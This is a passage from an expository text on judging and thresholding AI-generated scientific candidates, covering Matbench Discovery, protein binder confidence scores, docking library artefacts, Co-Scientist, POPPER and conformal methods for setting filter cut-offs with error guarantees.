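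Matbench Discovery tests how well models predict a crystal's distance from the hull. Its test set has 215,488 crystals generated by swapping elements in known structures. DFT places 32,942 of them, or 15.3 percent, on or below the hull, so the highest possible enrichment is about 6.5. The table compares five models, using figures from the paper and from the benchmark's leaderboard in late November 2026.

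| Model | Average error (eV per atom) | Stable share of crystals passed | Share of stable crystals passed | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGCNN | 0.138 | 44% | 61% | 2.9 |
| CGCNN+P | 0.113 | 39% | 69% | 2.6 |
| EquiformerV2 + DeNS | 0.036 | 77% | 86% | 5.0 |
| GNoME | 0.035 | 84% | 81% | 5.5 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 0.017 | 93% | 94% | 6.1 |

DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, added in October 2026, leads the overall ranking, which also covers other tasks. EquiformerV2 + DeNS led when Riebesell and colleagues revised their paper in late 2024. Of the crystals that model passed as stable, 23 percent were unstable, even though its average error of 0.036 eV per atom seems small.

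A model with a smaller average error can still be wrong about a larger share of the crystals it passes as stable, because many candidates lie close to the hull, the energy boundary between stable and unstable crystals. A small error there can change whether a crystal passes. If a model's errors follow a normal curve with an average size of 0.017 eV per atom, the same average as the current leader's, it would pass about 32 percent of crystals that are really 0.01 eV per atom above the hull, but almost none that are 0.1 above. The number of false passes therefore depends on how many candidates are near the hull as well as on the average error. CGCNN+P has a smaller average error than CGCNN, but its predictions cluster more tightly around the hull, and a larger share of the crystals it passes are unstable.

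Real errors don't follow a normal curve, either. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* lists an average error of 0.018 for eSEN-30M-OAM, a 2025 model. The model's root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, is almost four times that, so some of its predictions must be badly wrong. Riebesell and colleagues also found that models were more likely to pass a crystal well above the hull than to reject one equally far below it. They suspect the training data contained too many stable materials.

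A project that doesn't need every stable crystal can start with those the model predicts are furthest below the hull. Of the 10,000 crystals that EquiformerV2 + DeNS ranked as most stable, about 97 percent were stable, an enrichment of 6.33.

The best models score close to the benchmark's limit, but a real search may contain a smaller share of stable crystals. eSEN-30M-OAM passes 92.3 percent of stable crystals and 1.3 percent of unstable ones. If only 1 percent of candidates were stable and those rates held, its enrichment would rise from about 6 to 42, but more than half of the crystals it passed would be unstable.

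New discoveries can also change the labels. When the benchmark's stable crystals are added to the hull, only about 20,000 of the roughly 33,000 remain stable, because many compete with one another. A filter that passes several similar crystals may be right about each one under the original labels, even though only one would remain stable once all were added to the hull.

Riebesell and colleagues designed the benchmark to resemble a real search. The test crystals come from a discovery workflow, and models receive only the rough starting structure, before DFT has adjusted the positions of the atoms. But the DFT results already existed, and DFT is a substitute for laboratory experiments. It assumes absolute zero, and the calculations often use small repeating units, which can impose an orderly pattern that the real material wouldn't have. Some structures that appear stable would also collapse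 if slightly disturbed.

These limits help explain the dispute over GNoME, the system Google DeepMind used in 2023 to propose new crystals on a large scale. Critics questioned how useful its predictions were. GNoME's enrichment of 5.5 on the benchmark doesn't settle that question, because a crystal can pass a DFT check and still be impossible to make or useless.

### Confidence scores for designed proteins

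A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. Older methods of designing binders generally had success rates below 1 percent, and below 0.01 percent for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. Laboratories had to test thousands of designs to find a few that worked.

Structure-prediction models such as AlphaFold2 can help designers choose among protein binder designs. The designer starts with an intended shape for the binder and its target together, and AlphaFold2 predicts their shape from the amino-acid sequences and estimates its own error. A design passes if the prediction matches the intended shape and the estimated error is small. Two common scores are pLDDT, which measures confidence in the protein's local structure, and ipAE, which measures the expected error in the two proteins' positions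 relative to each other.

In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, Bennett and colleagues (2023) tested this filter prospectively. Its performance on older data had varied from target to target, so they chose four new targets, for which nobody could know in advance which scores would work. They generated about 2 million designs for each and tested about 20,000. Physics-based filters had selected roughly 15,000 of these, and the other 5,000 had an AlphaFold2 interface error below 10. They report that checking designs with AlphaFold2 or a similar model raised success rates nearly tenfold.

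Many later papers report how many designs pass such a filter, which is easy to mistake for how many would bind in a laboratory. In *AlphaDesign* (2025), 39.1 percent of designs with 50 amino acids met the usual computational criteria, but only 6 percent met stricter ones that Bennett and colleagues had proposed.

Passing the filter is also weaker evidence if the same model helped make the design. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* (2026) made some of its designs with BindCraft, which repeatedly adjusts a sequence to improve AlphaFold2's predictions. The researchers then ranked those designs by a confidence score for the interface. A design that benefits from a mistake in AlphaFold2 could do well at both stages, so a project that uses BindCraft should add a check from a different model.

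*Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* (2026) reports laboratory hit rates from Bits to Binders, a competition in which teams from 42 countries submitted 12,000 binders for CD20, a protein on human immune cells. The organizers built the binders into the receptors of T cells and found that 707 of them, or 5.9 percent, made the cells multiply in response to CD20. Teams' hit rates ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 percent.

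The organizers then looked for features associated with success and found that filtering by them would have nearly doubled the hit rate. This result is retrospective and covers only one target, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere. The gap between the best and worst teams was much larger, at sixty-fold, which suggests that a team with poor designs would gain more from changing its design method than from adding this filter.

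The competition also shows why failures need separate labels. Some of the features predicted whether a laboratory could synthesize a design's DNA or whether cells would produce the protein. If a protein never appears, the experiment can't test whether it would have bound to the target. If a project records every failure as "doesn't bind", its filter will be trained to treat these untested designs as non-binders.

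### Docking larger libraries of molecules

Drug researchers often start with molecules that suppliers can make to order. Docking software fits each one into a pocket on the target protein and estimates how strongly it would bind. Suppliers' catalogues now list close to 100 billion molecules, according to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (2026), but researchers usually look only at the best-scoring 0.01 percent or less.

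Larger libraries contain molecules that fit the pocket better, and the best docking scores improve roughly with the logarithm of library size. But *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* (2024) explains that larger libraries are also more likely to contain molecules that score well only because of a flaw in the software. Suppose one molecule in 10 million triggers such a flaw and scores better than any real binder. A library of 1 million molecules probably contains none of these, but a library of 10 billion contains about 1,000. A laboratory that ordered the 500 best-scoring molecules from the larger library would get no real binders, even though that library contains more of them than the smaller one.

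Laboratory tests suggest that artefacts have not cancelled the benefits of larger libraries so far. The ChemSTEP paper cites side-by-side comparisons in which larger libraries seemed to give higher hit rates and stronger binders. Real binders seem to have improved faster than artefacts have crowded them out, but this may not continue as libraries grow from billions to trillions.

A project can check whether artefacts fill the top of a docking ranking by also testing some lower-ranked molecules. *G protein-coupled receptors* (2021) describes how Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor and tested molecules with a range of scores. The hit rate fell almost steadily as scores got worse, as it should with a useful score. If artefacts had filled the top of the list, the best-scoring molecules would have had a lower hit rate than those just below them. Human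 inspection of the docked molecules led to stronger binders but did not improve the hit rate.

In prospective tests, the D4 project had a hit rate of 24 percent, and a similar search for molecules that bind a melatonin receptor had a hit rate of 39 percent. The D4 results implied that about one molecule in 873 would bind at a concentration of 1 micromolar or less. Dividing 24 percent by that base rate gives an enrichment of about 200, but the true figure must be lower because the 24 percent includes weaker binders. *Pharmacological Chaperones and Protein Conformational Diseases* (2023) cites an analysis of more than 400 virtual screening studies, in which hit rates ranged from 1 to 40 percent. Readers should check how strongly a molecule had to bind to count as a hit before comparing these rates.

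Docking billions of molecules takes so much computing time that some researchers run another filter first. In *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* (2025), researchers docked 1 million random molecules and trained a classifier on the scores to predict which others would score well. Their method controls the classifier's error rate only for predicting docking scores, so passing an artefact that docks well and rejecting a real binder that docks badly both count as correct predictions.

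### Co-Scientist's tournament

A biological hypothesis may have no energy or docking score to rank it by. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on the Gemini language model, ranks hypotheses in a tournament instead. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the process:

1. One agent proposes hypotheses from the scientific literature, and another groups similar ones to keep the search varied.
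2. A reviewing agent checks them for correctness, quality and novelty, with the help of web searches and scientific databases.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, often through a simulated debate, and updates their ratings.
4. Another agent refines and combines the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a player gains more points for beating a stronger opponent. A hypothesis would still come first if every hypothesis in the tournament were false, because an Elo rating measures how it does against the others, not the probability that it is true.

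In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured these ratings for 203 research goals and found that later hypotheses scored higher than earlier ones. But the system used Gemini to rate its own hypotheses, so the later ones may only have been closer to what Gemini rates highly. Human experts also compared Co-Scientist with three other models on 11 goals, ranking the outputs from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random rankings would average 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues call the ratings subjective and the study small.

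The laboratory tests are more informative. Co-Scientist looked for approved drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and oncologists chose five from its 30 top-ranked candidates. Three of the five inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells. In a harder test, the system had to find drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against the disease. Experts chose three candidates, of which only KIRA6 worked. In one line of leukaemia cells, it took effect at about one-eighteenth of the concentration it needed in non-leukaemia cells.

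Four successes in eight prospective tests is encouraging, but measuring the tournament's enrichment would require testing low-ranked or randomly chosen drugs under the same conditions. The experts' choices may also account for part of the success. A drug that works on cells can still fail in patients. Binimetinib, one of the first three successes, had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with heavily treated patients.

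In another test, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread among bacterial species. It proposed that this DNA uses the tails of different viruses, which matched a result the researchers had found but not yet published. This is good evidence that the system can produce a correct hypothesis, but one match doesn't show how often its top-ranked hypotheses are wrong.

In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated chemical reactor. Co-Scientist designed a safe route to MXenes, a family of two-dimensional materials, and the reactor produced a layered material with key structural similarities to them. A laboratory with this kind of connection could test hypotheses from across the ranking to learn whether a high Elo rating predicts success.

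### Predicting which machine-learning idea will win

Machine learning has an advantage over biology here, because thousands of papers report how competing methods scored on the same benchmarks. Wen and colleagues used these results to test whether a model could read descriptions of two ideas from the same paper and predict which would do better on more of the benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that found and summarized relevant earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea in both orders of presentation.

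The system was right on 77 percent of the pairs. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored about 52 percent, and reasoning models such as o3 did little better. Evidently, a model with broad knowledge of machine learning can still be poor at predicting which idea will work until it is trained on past results.

Human experts also found the task hard. Groups of five researchers voted on the likely winner in 45 pairs on language-model topics, with each researcher spending an average of nine minutes on a pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), while the system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). When Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after seeing the results, the experts were right on 27. The system beat the majority vote by only seven pairs, and experts might do better if they spent a day on each idea.

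The closest test to real use had 33 pairs, each comparing an unpublished idea with its baseline. The system picked the better one in 21 pairs, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, and always picking the baseline might also beat 50 percent. The test was retrospective because other researchers had already run the experiments, but the results couldn't have been in the system's training data.

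Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system relied on superficial features. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead the system to pick them. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other features that winning ideas might share, such as complexity. On average, the system was right 81 percent of the time when a feature favoured the winner and 69 percent when it favoured the loser, so reliance on these features explains only part of its success.

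Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that small fine-tuned models could match or beat frontier models at a similar task. They add that their experiments don't yet measure how much such a model would help people choose ideas.

Wang and colleagues gave language models records of past experiments instead of fine-tuning them. In one test, Claude Opus 5 chose 3 of 16 proposed changes to the training of a small language model. On average, the best of three random choices fell short of the best available improvement by 0.0132 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Claude's choices fell short by 0.0028 without records and by 0.0007 with records of 320 earlier experiments.

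Records of past experiments mattered more than the choice of model. Among 13 language models, the weakest ranked the changes slightly better with records than the strongest did without them. A laboratory should therefore keep a record of every experiment, including the failures, though it may not always need a language model to use those records. When the task was to speed up a model's responses, a simple method that averages the results of the most similar past experiments made better choices than Claude did with the same records.

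Records from one setting can also mislead in another. Most earlier experiments with variants of Muon, an algorithm for training neural networks, had shown improvements. The simple method therefore predicted that a Muon variant would improve Nanochat, another small language model, by 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Without any records, Claude predicted that the variant would make Nanochat worse by 0.035, apparently because it took Nanochat's existing setup into account.

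All of these comparisons used experiments with known results. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) put a predictor inside a working research agent to choose which experiments to run. Without it, the agent scored 0.684 on a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. A predictor that read plans, code and earlier results raised the score to 0.711, and one that could also run small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. Both versions took about 15 hours to match the original agent's performance at 24 hours. The result covers only one agent and one benchmark, but it is the best evidence so far that predicting outcomes reduces the number of experiments needed in practice.

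### Testing hypotheses with POPPER

Some hypotheses can be tested with existing data. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system of language-model agents that looks for such tests and runs them. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, which is that the proposed relationship doesn't exist. If it succeeds, the proposed hypothesis passes.

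For each hypothesis, POPPER repeats these steps:

1. A design agent proposes something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, and a statistical test of it. The agent sees how the available data are organized but not the data themselves, so it can't choose a test because the answer looks favourable.
2. Another language model checks that the test is relevant and discards it if not.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis. It returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.
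4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, which measures evidence against the null hypothesis, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
5. The hypothesis passes if the product reaches a set level. Otherwise POPPER tries another test, until it reaches its limit.

An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most one dollar. Someone who keeps betting the whole amount has at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching ten dollars, no matter when they stop. POPPER can therefore keep testing until the product reaches 10 and still limit false passes to 10 percent. In general, for a limit α, the product must reach 1/α. The conversion from a p-value p is

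e = κp^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. The published figures match κ = 1/2, which makes e equal to 1 divided by twice the square root of p.

| Test | p-value | Evidence after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Does ZAP70's protein physically interact with others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
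| Does ZAP70's activity correlate with that of related genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway? | No result | Not listed |
| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with immune traits linked to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The product passed 10 after the fourth test, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis. The uninformative first test halved the product, and the final value implies that the failed third test halved it again. Counting these tests matters because a system that could ignore its unsuccessful tests would eventually accept almost any hypothesis.

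With the false-positive limit set at 10 percent, POPPER was tested on three sets of problems and passed 8 to 10 percent of false hypotheses and 58 to 64 percent of true ones. When Huang and colleagues removed the relevance check, the share of false hypotheses that passed on the interleukin-2 problems rose from 8 to 34 percent. Replacing e-values with Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, raised it to 26 percent. On the same problems, nine computational biologists had similar error rates to POPPER but took almost ten times as long.

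Used as a filter, POPPER would still reject about 40 percent of valid hypotheses. If 5 percent of hypotheses were true, and POPPER passed 60 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones, about 24 percent of the hypotheses it passed would be true, or 4.8 times the original share. Limiting false passes to 10 percent of false hypotheses therefore does not guarantee that 90 percent of the passed hypotheses are true.

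The guarantee also depends on the agents choosing relevant tests and calculating p-values correctly. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, POPPER accepted 78 percent of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Huang and colleagues examined failures and found that the most common cause was misread p-values, at 36 percent. In another 17 percent, the test didn't follow from the hypothesis.

All of these tests used existing datasets, and their false hypotheses were easier to reject than many false hypotheses that researchers would actually propose. Huang and colleagues created them by shuffling the columns of each dataset, which removes any relationship between the variables. But two genes may be active in the same tissues because a third gene controls both, and POPPER could detect that correlation and wrongly conclude that one regulates the other. Before relying on such a system, a project should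 test it on plausible hypotheses that experiments have already refuted, using the original data.

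## Setting the pass threshold and checking that it holds

To set a threshold that minimises expected loss, a project needs scores that are accurate probabilities. If it instead caps an error rate, the scores only have to rank candidates well, but the project also needs labelled candidates to choose the threshold.

### Scores that rank and scores that are probabilities

A score can rank candidates well and still be badly wrong as a probability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, each with an estimated probability of at least 50 percent that the model could resolve it. Thirteen turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model then resolved nine of the other 87. These forecasts were about solving a problem, whereas a filter judges a finished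 candidate, but both can be checked with a reliability table, which groups the predictions into bands and compares the average probability in each band with the share that came true.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated probability | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
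| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

If the stated probabilities had been right, the model would have resolved about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it resolved 9. The ranking was still useful, because the model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75 percent or more, but only 5 of the other 70.

Scores this inflated would waste expert time under the cost rule. In the earlier example of a 40-expert-day experiment, a design needed a 41 percent chance of working to be worth testing. All 87 conjectures would clear that threshold on their stated probabilities, even though the actual success rate in every band was below it.

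The usual summary of a reliability table is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band. Here it is 0.51. A low error doesn't prove that a score is useful, though. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to the overall success rate has no calibration error. Here, a forecast of 10.3 percent for every conjecture would have been perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't have helped anyone choose among them.

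On *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, Claude Opus 4.8's stated confidence in its proofs had a calibration error of only about 2 percent. But a verifier accepted only about 2 percent of those proofs, so the model could have achieved this just by always stating low confidence.

Checking the top band separately is also useful, because a strict filter passes only candidates from that band. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), most models were badly overconfident at their highest confidence level. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error below 0.01 at that level.

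If the ranking is good, the probabilities are fairly easy to repair. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to labelled candidates:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

Here s is the score, q is the repaired probability, and a and b are the values that best fit the labels. If a is positive, the order of the candidates stays the same. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of curve to decide whether a verifier's warning is reliable enough for a model to rewrite its answer, since a false warning can make the model replace a correct answer.

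The repaired probabilities become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose a certain score meant a 37.5 percent chance of being valid when 10 percent of candidates were valid. If only 2 percent are valid now and nothing else has changed, the same score means a chance of about 10 percent.

### Why a threshold flatters the data that chose it

Suppose a project has 50 valid test solutions and wants to reject at most 5 percent of valid candidates. Higher scores mean more suspicious solutions. The project lowers the threshold as far as it can without rejecting more than two of the 50, then reports a false-rejection rate of 4 percent. Because it chose the threshold using those same 50 solutions, the expected rate on new valid candidates is higher, at 3/51 or 5.9 percent if no two scores are equal. With a threshold set this way, the true rate will exceed 5 percent about 54 percent of the time.

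A larger sample reduces the size of the overshoot but hardly reduces how often it happens. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 examples of the class to be protected. When the threshold kept the observed error at or below 5 percent, the true error was below 5 percent only about half the time. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

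### A cut-off with a guarantee

To be reasonably sure of meeting its cap, a project has to set a more cautious threshold than the sample suggests. For OSVerify, Nie and colleagues used a procedure from Nie, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *FACTTEST*, a method for deciding when a language model should decline to answer a question. FactTest limits the share of wrong answers that get through. OSVerify's version limits the share of valid solutions that the filter rejects:

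1. Collect n valid candidates that played no part in building the filter.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a target false-rejection rate τ and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding it.
4. Find the smallest k for which the probability below is at most δ.
5. Reject a new candidate only if its score is strictly above the kth smallest score.

The probability in step 4 is

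Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − τ)^j τ^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. It is the chance that at least k of the n valid candidates would pass if the true false-rejection rate were exactly τ. If that chance is small and k of them do pass, the true rate is probably below τ.

Nie and colleagues set the cut-off using 100 valid solutions to Putnam problems, none of which appeared in the test set. They wanted a false-rejection rate of at most 5 percent, with 90 percent confidence, so δ was 0.10. If the true rate were 5 percent, the filter would reject at most one of 100 valid solutions 3.7 percent of the time, and at most two 11.8 percent of the time. Because 11.8 percent exceeds the 10 percent that δ allows, they could accept only one rejection. The cut-off therefore had to be the 99th smallest score, with at most one of the 100 solutions above it.

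For voting on whole solutions, this cut-off passed everything. At least two of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 rejections in 16 votes, so the 99th smallest score was 16. The filter could reject only solutions with more than 16 rejections, which is impossible. When the researchers chose the threshold on the test solutions, voting had appeared to reject 38.4 percent of the invalid ones under the same cap.

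OSVerify's cut-off was 15, so it rejected any solution with an error rated substantial in all 16 votes. It rejected 45 of the 58 invalid test solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. With a target of 10 percent, the cut-off was the 95th smallest score. Voting then rejected 17 invalid solutions and 1 valid one, while OSVerify rejected 47 invalid solutions and 3 valid ones.

Voting failed partly because its score is coarse. A proof that the judge rejects 95 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of being rejected in all 16 votes, so it often gets the same score as one the judge always rejects. More votes per solution might have produced a usable cut-off.

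The result for valid solutions is also imprecise. OSVerify rejected 2 of 50 (4 percent), but the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so the test alone can't show that OSVerify meets the 5 percent cap. The evidence for that comes from the 100 calibration solutions and applies only to solutions like them.

### How many valid examples it takes

Even if the filter passes every calibration example, the procedure needs enough examples to satisfy (1 − τ)^n ≤ δ. At 90 percent confidence, a 5 percent cap requires at least 45 valid examples, and a 1 percent cap requires at least 230. With fewer, FactTest would have the model decline every question, and OSVerify's version would pass every candidate.

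With the minimum number of examples, the filter must not reject any, so a single unusual example can ruin the threshold. Under a 5 percent cap, larger sets allow it to reject up to 1 of 100 examples, 5 of 200 or 18 of 500.

If 2 percent of candidates are valid, experts would have to review about 2,250 unfiltered candidates to find 45 valid ones, or 11,500 to find 230. Most projects therefore can't certify a 1 percent cap unless they have another source of valid examples.

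Experts don't always need to label everything. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (2026) considers systems that produce a ranked list of attempts at each problem. A project may want to know how far down the list reviewers must read to find an acceptable attempt. Suppose it has 100 calibration problems, records the position of the first acceptable attempt for each, and needs the 95th smallest position. If experts have found an acceptable attempt among the first three for 95 problems, and have rejected the first two attempts for six problems, the answer must be three and they can stop labeling.

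For filters that can leave some candidates undecided, Rava and Gang choose both cut-offs from labelled data and test the two error rates separately, using valid candidates for one and invalid candidates for the other. Their guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but more candidates will then be undecided.

### Limiting the share of false passes

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) introduced conformal selection for screening tasks such as drug discovery, where failed tests are expensive. The method limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of passed candidates that are invalid.

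High overall reliability isn't enough to limit that share. In one data set of molecules tested against HIV, only 3 percent were active. Jin and Candès applied a standard prediction method that guarantees a 90 percent success rate across all molecules, but about 80 percent of the molecules it picked as active were inactive. The method met its guarantee mostly by predicting "active or inactive" for other molecules, an answer that can't be wrong.

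Conformal selection works as follows, this time with higher scores for more promising candidates:

1. Score n labelled calibration candidates, both valid and invalid, and m new ones.
2. For each new candidate, count the invalid calibration candidates that score higher. Add 1 and divide by n + 1. The result, p, estimates the chance that a random candidate is invalid and scores at least this well.
3. Rank the new candidates. If the filter passed the top k, it could expect about m × p false passes, using the p of the kth candidate. Dividing by k gives their estimated share.
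4. Find the largest k for which this share is within the target, and pass the top k candidates.

Suppose a team has 10 new candidates and 99 calibration candidates, 79 of which are invalid. The team wants at most 20 percent of the candidates it passes to be invalid. The table shows the six new candidates with the highest scores.

| New candidate | Invalid calibration candidates scoring higher | p | Expected false passes if the filter stops here | Estimated share |
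|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |
| B | 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10% |
| C | 3 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 13% |
| D | 5 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 15% |
| E | 11 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 24% |
| F | 20 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 35% |

The filter passes A to D as long as the estimate stays above 20 percent for the remaining four. The 20 percent limit applies to the average over many batches, so two of the four could be wrong in any one batch.

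On the HIV data, Jin and Candès screened about 8,000 molecules at a time. With a target of 10 percent false passes, the method picked about 26 molecules and found 8 percent of the active ones. With a target of 50 percent, it picked about 240 and found 41 percent. In both cases the actual share of false passes was just under the target.

Jin and Candès note that users can reverse the method to limit the share of valid candidates among the rejects. This is a weak safeguard when valid candidates are rare. If 2 percent of candidates are valid, a filter that rejects everything would meet a 5 percent limit, because only 2 percent of its rejects would be valid.

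The original method also fixes the ranking in advance. *ACS* (2025) lets scientists change their priorities as results arrive, for instance to test a more varied set of molecules. It preserves the error limit by controlling what information they can use at each step.

### When new candidates differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that if new candidates were shuffled together with the calibration set, nobody could tell from the scores which ones were new. The order-statistic cut-off needs this only for valid candidates, so it still works if the base rate changes, as long as valid candidates score as before.

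Conformal selection is more sensitive to the base rate. If half of the calibration candidates are valid but only 2 percent of the new ones are, invalid candidates are almost twice as common in the new batch as in the calibration set. With the limit on false passes set at 20 percent, the actual rate could then reach 39 percent.

A filter can fail on a new generator for trivial reasons. Polat and colleagues built a verifier that extracts chemical formulas from a model's answer and looks them up in a database. It caught 82 percent of wrong molecular formulas in their main experiment. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's formulas were wrong, but the verifier caught almost none of these errors because the model wrote its formulas with special subscript characters that the software couldn't read.

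The threshold may also fail on harder problems. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that leading models were more than 90 percent accurate at judging proofs in one benchmark. But when GPT-5 judged 48 incorrect proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, it passed seven. That false-pass rate of 15 percent might be acceptable elsewhere, but here reviewers would have read seven proofs without finding a correct one.

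Using a verifier in another field can change what counts as correct. When Polat and colleagues checked band gaps, an electronic property of materials, their reference values came from a type of calculation that gives lower values than experiments do. The verifier flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the labels are wrong for the new use.

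In drug discovery, the calibration molecules may be ones chemists tested because they looked promising. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that conformal selection is a poor fit for designed biological sequences, because they come from a generator rather than a fixed pool. A generator that learns to satisfy the filter causes a further shift that no random sample of its earlier outputs would reveal.

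Repeated attempts at the same problem also weaken the guarantee, because the calculation treats each example as independent. A set of 100 valid solutions to only ten problems provides much less evidence than valid solutions to 100 different problems. A project should therefore divide its data by problem, so that no problem appears in both the calibration and test sets.

If the mix of candidates has changed but nothing else has, a project can adjust its calibration set. Suppose half of its valid examples are from algebra and half from combinatorics, but it expects 80 percent of new valid candidates to be from algebra. FactTest's method would keep all the algebra examples and a random quarter of the combinatorics ones. A set of 100 would shrink to about 62, which is still enough to certify a 5 percent cap. The adjustment works only if the project knows the new mix and already has examples of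 every kind of candidate in it. In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues developed a related method for cases where the mix keeps changing.

### Valid candidates that nobody reviews

Experts normally review only the candidates that pass, so their verdicts show the filter's precision but not how many valid candidates it rejected.

Results that reviewers have confirmed make a misleading calibration set because the filter has already passed all of them. The false-rejection rate measured on these results would be close to zero no matter how many valid candidates the filter had discarded. The labelled examples have to come from an unfiltered sample or from a source that doesn't depend on the filter.

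One remedy is for experts to audit a random sample of the rejects. Suppose a filter has rejected 10,000 candidates, and experts audit 300 of them and find no valid ones. They can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the rejects are valid. (When an audit of n candidates finds no valid ones, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.) But the rejects could still include as many as 100 valid results. If reviewers have confirmed 100 valid results among the passed candidates, the filter may have rejected anywhere from none to about half of the valid candidates.

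To show that the false-rejection rate was below 5 percent in this example, experts would have to read about 3,900 of the 10,000 rejects and find no valid candidates. Audits are therefore much better for detecting a serious failure than for confirming that the rate is below a strict limit. If the filter had rejected 1,000 valid candidates, an audit of 300 rejects would find about 30 of them.

Audits can find more of the wrongly rejected results if they concentrate on candidates near the threshold. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a verifier that reviews each proof eight times and rejects it if any review finds an error. The paper's human audit separately samples proofs in which exactly one review found an error, because that review alone caused the rejection.

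Sampling more heavily near the threshold leaves less certainty about the other rejects. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 rejects are near the threshold, and experts read 200 of those and 100 of the other 9,500. If they find four valid candidates in the first group and none in the second, the best estimate is that the filter rejected ten valid candidates. But the second group could still contain as many as 280 valid candidates.

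The audit should also show that rejected candidates are much less likely to be valid than passed ones. *Theoria* (2026) points out that if the two groups are about equally likely to be valid, the verification contributes nothing.

A project can also plant candidates that it knows to be valid and count how many the filter rejects. This takes far fewer examples than an audit because every planted candidate provides evidence about false rejections. If the filter passes all 59 planted candidates, the project can be 95 percent confident that the filter would reject fewer than 5 percent of similar ones.

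Making them similar is hard because published proofs are usually more polished than a generator's output, and the verifier's model may have seen those proofs during training. Both differences would make the filter look more lenient towards valid work than it is. OSVerify's two rejections among the official Putnam solutions are therefore weak evidence of how often it would reject valid but clumsy machine-written proofs.

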